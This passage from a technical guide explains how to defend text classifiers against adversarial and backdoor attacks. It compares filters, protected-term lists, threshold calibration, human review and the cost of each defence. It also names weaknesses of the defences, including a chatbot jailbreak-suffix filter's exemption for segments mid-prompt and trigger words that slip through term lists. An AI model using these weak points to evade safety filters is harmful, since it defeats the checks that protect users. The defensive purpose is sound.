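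This approach leaves the classifier unprotected against any attack the detector misses. An attacker will look for changes that fool both the detector and the classifier, so the tester should attack them together.

### Protecting a list of terms

A list of protected terms prevents a corrector or filter from changing those terms. A hospital could start with its drug catalogue and common diagnoses, then add the valid words that the defence damages in a sample of its own messages.

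*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses a small list of this kind in a filter for chatbot prompts. The filter targets strings, often gibberish, that attackers add to the end of a prompt to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. It splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and a BERT classifier marks each one as normal or suspicious. If a suspicious segment consists only of the word "question" or "answer", the filter changes its mark to normal. Khachaturov and Mullins found that this reduced false positives on benign prompts. Because the whole segment has to match, an attacker cannot protect a long string by putting "answer" in it.

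The filter also clears a single suspicious segment with normal segments on both sides. Khachaturov and Mullins found that real attack strings rarely appear in that position. This exemption would weaken the defence if an attacker found a string that works in the middle of a prompt.

The main weakness of a list of protected medical terms is that an attacker can swap one term for another on the list, such as "dysphagia" for "dysphasia". If the defence votes on randomised copies of the text, the protected word stays in every copy, so the vote cannot cancel its effect. A backdoor trigger on the list will also get past the defence.

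After adding a list, the tester should repeat the paired comparison on benign text and run an attack that can insert only listed words. If that attack succeeds often, the developer can shorten the list, or exempt its terms from deletion but still count them in the suspicion score for the whole message.

### Using a language model from the same field

A perplexity filter deletes medical terms partly because its language model has rarely seen them. The earlier example of a five-word clinical note assumed a perplexity of 400 and a term 10,000 times less probable than an ordinary word, which raised the perplexity by about 2,100. Suppose a model trained on clinical notes gives the rest of the note a perplexity of 50 and finds the term only 10 times less probable than an ordinary word. The increase is then:

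$$50 \times 10^{1/5} - 50 \approx 29$$

A meaningless trigger that is still 10,000 times less probable would add about 265. A threshold of 100 would therefore delete the trigger and keep the diagnosis. These figures are invented, so the organisation would need to check that the gap is as wide on its own notes.

The drawback is that the filter will no longer detect triggers that look like medical language. "Cf", a common trigger in backdoor experiments, is also an abbreviation for cystic fibrosis. A model trained on clinical notes may treat it as ordinary text, whereas a general model would be more likely to flag it. The developer also has to set a new threshold, because the two models produce scores on different scales.

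### Setting thresholds on local text

Calibrating a filter on an organisation's own benign messages controls the false-positive rate, but it can reduce the number of attacks the filter catches. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve, attacked texts score three standard deviations higher on average with the same spread, and the threshold flags 5% of benign texts. The filter then catches about 91% of attacks. If local benign messages score one standard deviation higher than the original test texts, the organisation must raise the threshold by the same amount to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The filter still catches about 91% of attacks if attacks on local messages also score one standard deviation higher, but only about 64% if attack scores do not change.

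The organisation can find out which is closer to the truth by attacking a sample of its own messages. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the threshold.

Undetected attacks in the calibration sample can also make the threshold too high. Suppose 1% of the supposedly benign messages are attacks, and they have the highest scores in the sample. If the organisation sets the threshold so that 0.5% of the sample exceeds it, half of those attacks will pass. Staff should therefore read the highest-scoring messages before using the sample.

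### Sending flagged messages to a person

The system can send a message containing a suspicious word to someone who can read it in context, instead of deleting the word. Khachaturov and Mullins' filter has a setting that raises a warning so that the operator can log the prompt or pass it on. The reviewer needs the unaltered message because a filter may have removed the word that shows what the sender meant.

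The filter in the earlier example, with a 5% false-positive rate, raised 575 alarms per 10,000 messages. Staff would need about 19 hours to review them at two minutes each. An attacker could also overwhelm the staff by sending many suspicious messages, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

With a filter that deletes words, the system can reduce this work by classifying both the original and the shortened text. If the labels match, the system keeps the original message and uses that label. If they differ, it sends the message to a person. This keeps all of the filter's protection, provided the person chooses the right label, because the deletions did not change the labels of the messages that nobody checks. In Qi and colleagues' test of ONION, at most 524 of 1,821 benign sentences would have needed review, and probably far fewer, since many deletions would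 not have changed the label.

The tester should measure the reviewers' accuracy too, for example by mixing messages with known labels into their queue. Delays can also cause harm, so urgent medical referrals may need a separate queue.

### Calculating which defence costs less

An organisation can combine clean accuracy and protection by putting a price on each kind of error. Let $a$ be the share of incoming messages that attackers have altered. If a defence mislabels a share $e_b$ of benign messages and $e_a$ of attacked ones, and each error costs $C_b$ or $C_a$, the average cost per message is:

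$$(1-a)\,e_b\,C_b + a\,e_a\,C_a$$

Take PGD and TTSO++ in Wang and Lin's test on film-review sentences. PGD mislabels 7.36% of benign texts and 91.27% of those attacked with TextFooler. TTSO++ mislabels 8.24% and 56.73%. Suppose a lost benign message costs \$5 in staff time and a missed attack costs \$50. For 10,000 messages, the total costs are:

| Attacked messages | PGD | TTSO++ |
|---|---|---|
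| 0 | \$3,680 | \$4,120 |
| 10 | \$4,130 | \$4,400 |
| 25 | \$4,810 | \$4,820 |
| 100 | \$8,210 | \$6,920 |
| 500 | \$26,310 | \$18,100 |

PGD is cheaper when attacks are very rare, and TTSO++ when they are more common. The choice reverses at the attack rate $a^*$ where the extra benign errors of TTSO++ cost as much as the attacks it prevents:

$$\frac{a^*}{1-a^*} = \frac{(0.0824-0.0736)\times 5}{(0.9127-0.5673)\times 50} \approx 0.00255$$

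The choice therefore reverses at an attack rate of about 0.25%, or one message in 390. That threshold would be about 2.5% if a missed attack cost \$5, and about 0.025% if it cost \$500.

The break-even rate is a rough estimate, because the classifiers' clean accuracy differs by only 16 sentences out of 1,821. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 4% of sentences, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 1.8 percentage points, which puts the break-even rate anywhere from zero to about 0.5%. The rate also depends on the attacker. It rises to about 1.7% if real attackers can't query the classifier repeatedly and TTSO++ prevents only 5 more errors per 100 attacks than PGD.

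An organisation can use the same method to decide whether to add a filter. Suppose it already uses TTSO++ and is considering a filter that flags 5% of benign messages and 80% of attacks, regardless of how the classifier would have labelled them. If the filter rejects the messages it flags, the organisation loses correct labels for about 4.6% of all benign messages. The filter's benefit outweighs this loss only if more than about 1% of messages are attacks.

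If staff instead read each flagged message for \$1 and always label it correctly, the break-even attack rate falls to about 0.13%, or one message in 750. At attack rates between 0.13% and 1%, the same filter saves money when staff review the flagged messages and loses money when it rejects them.
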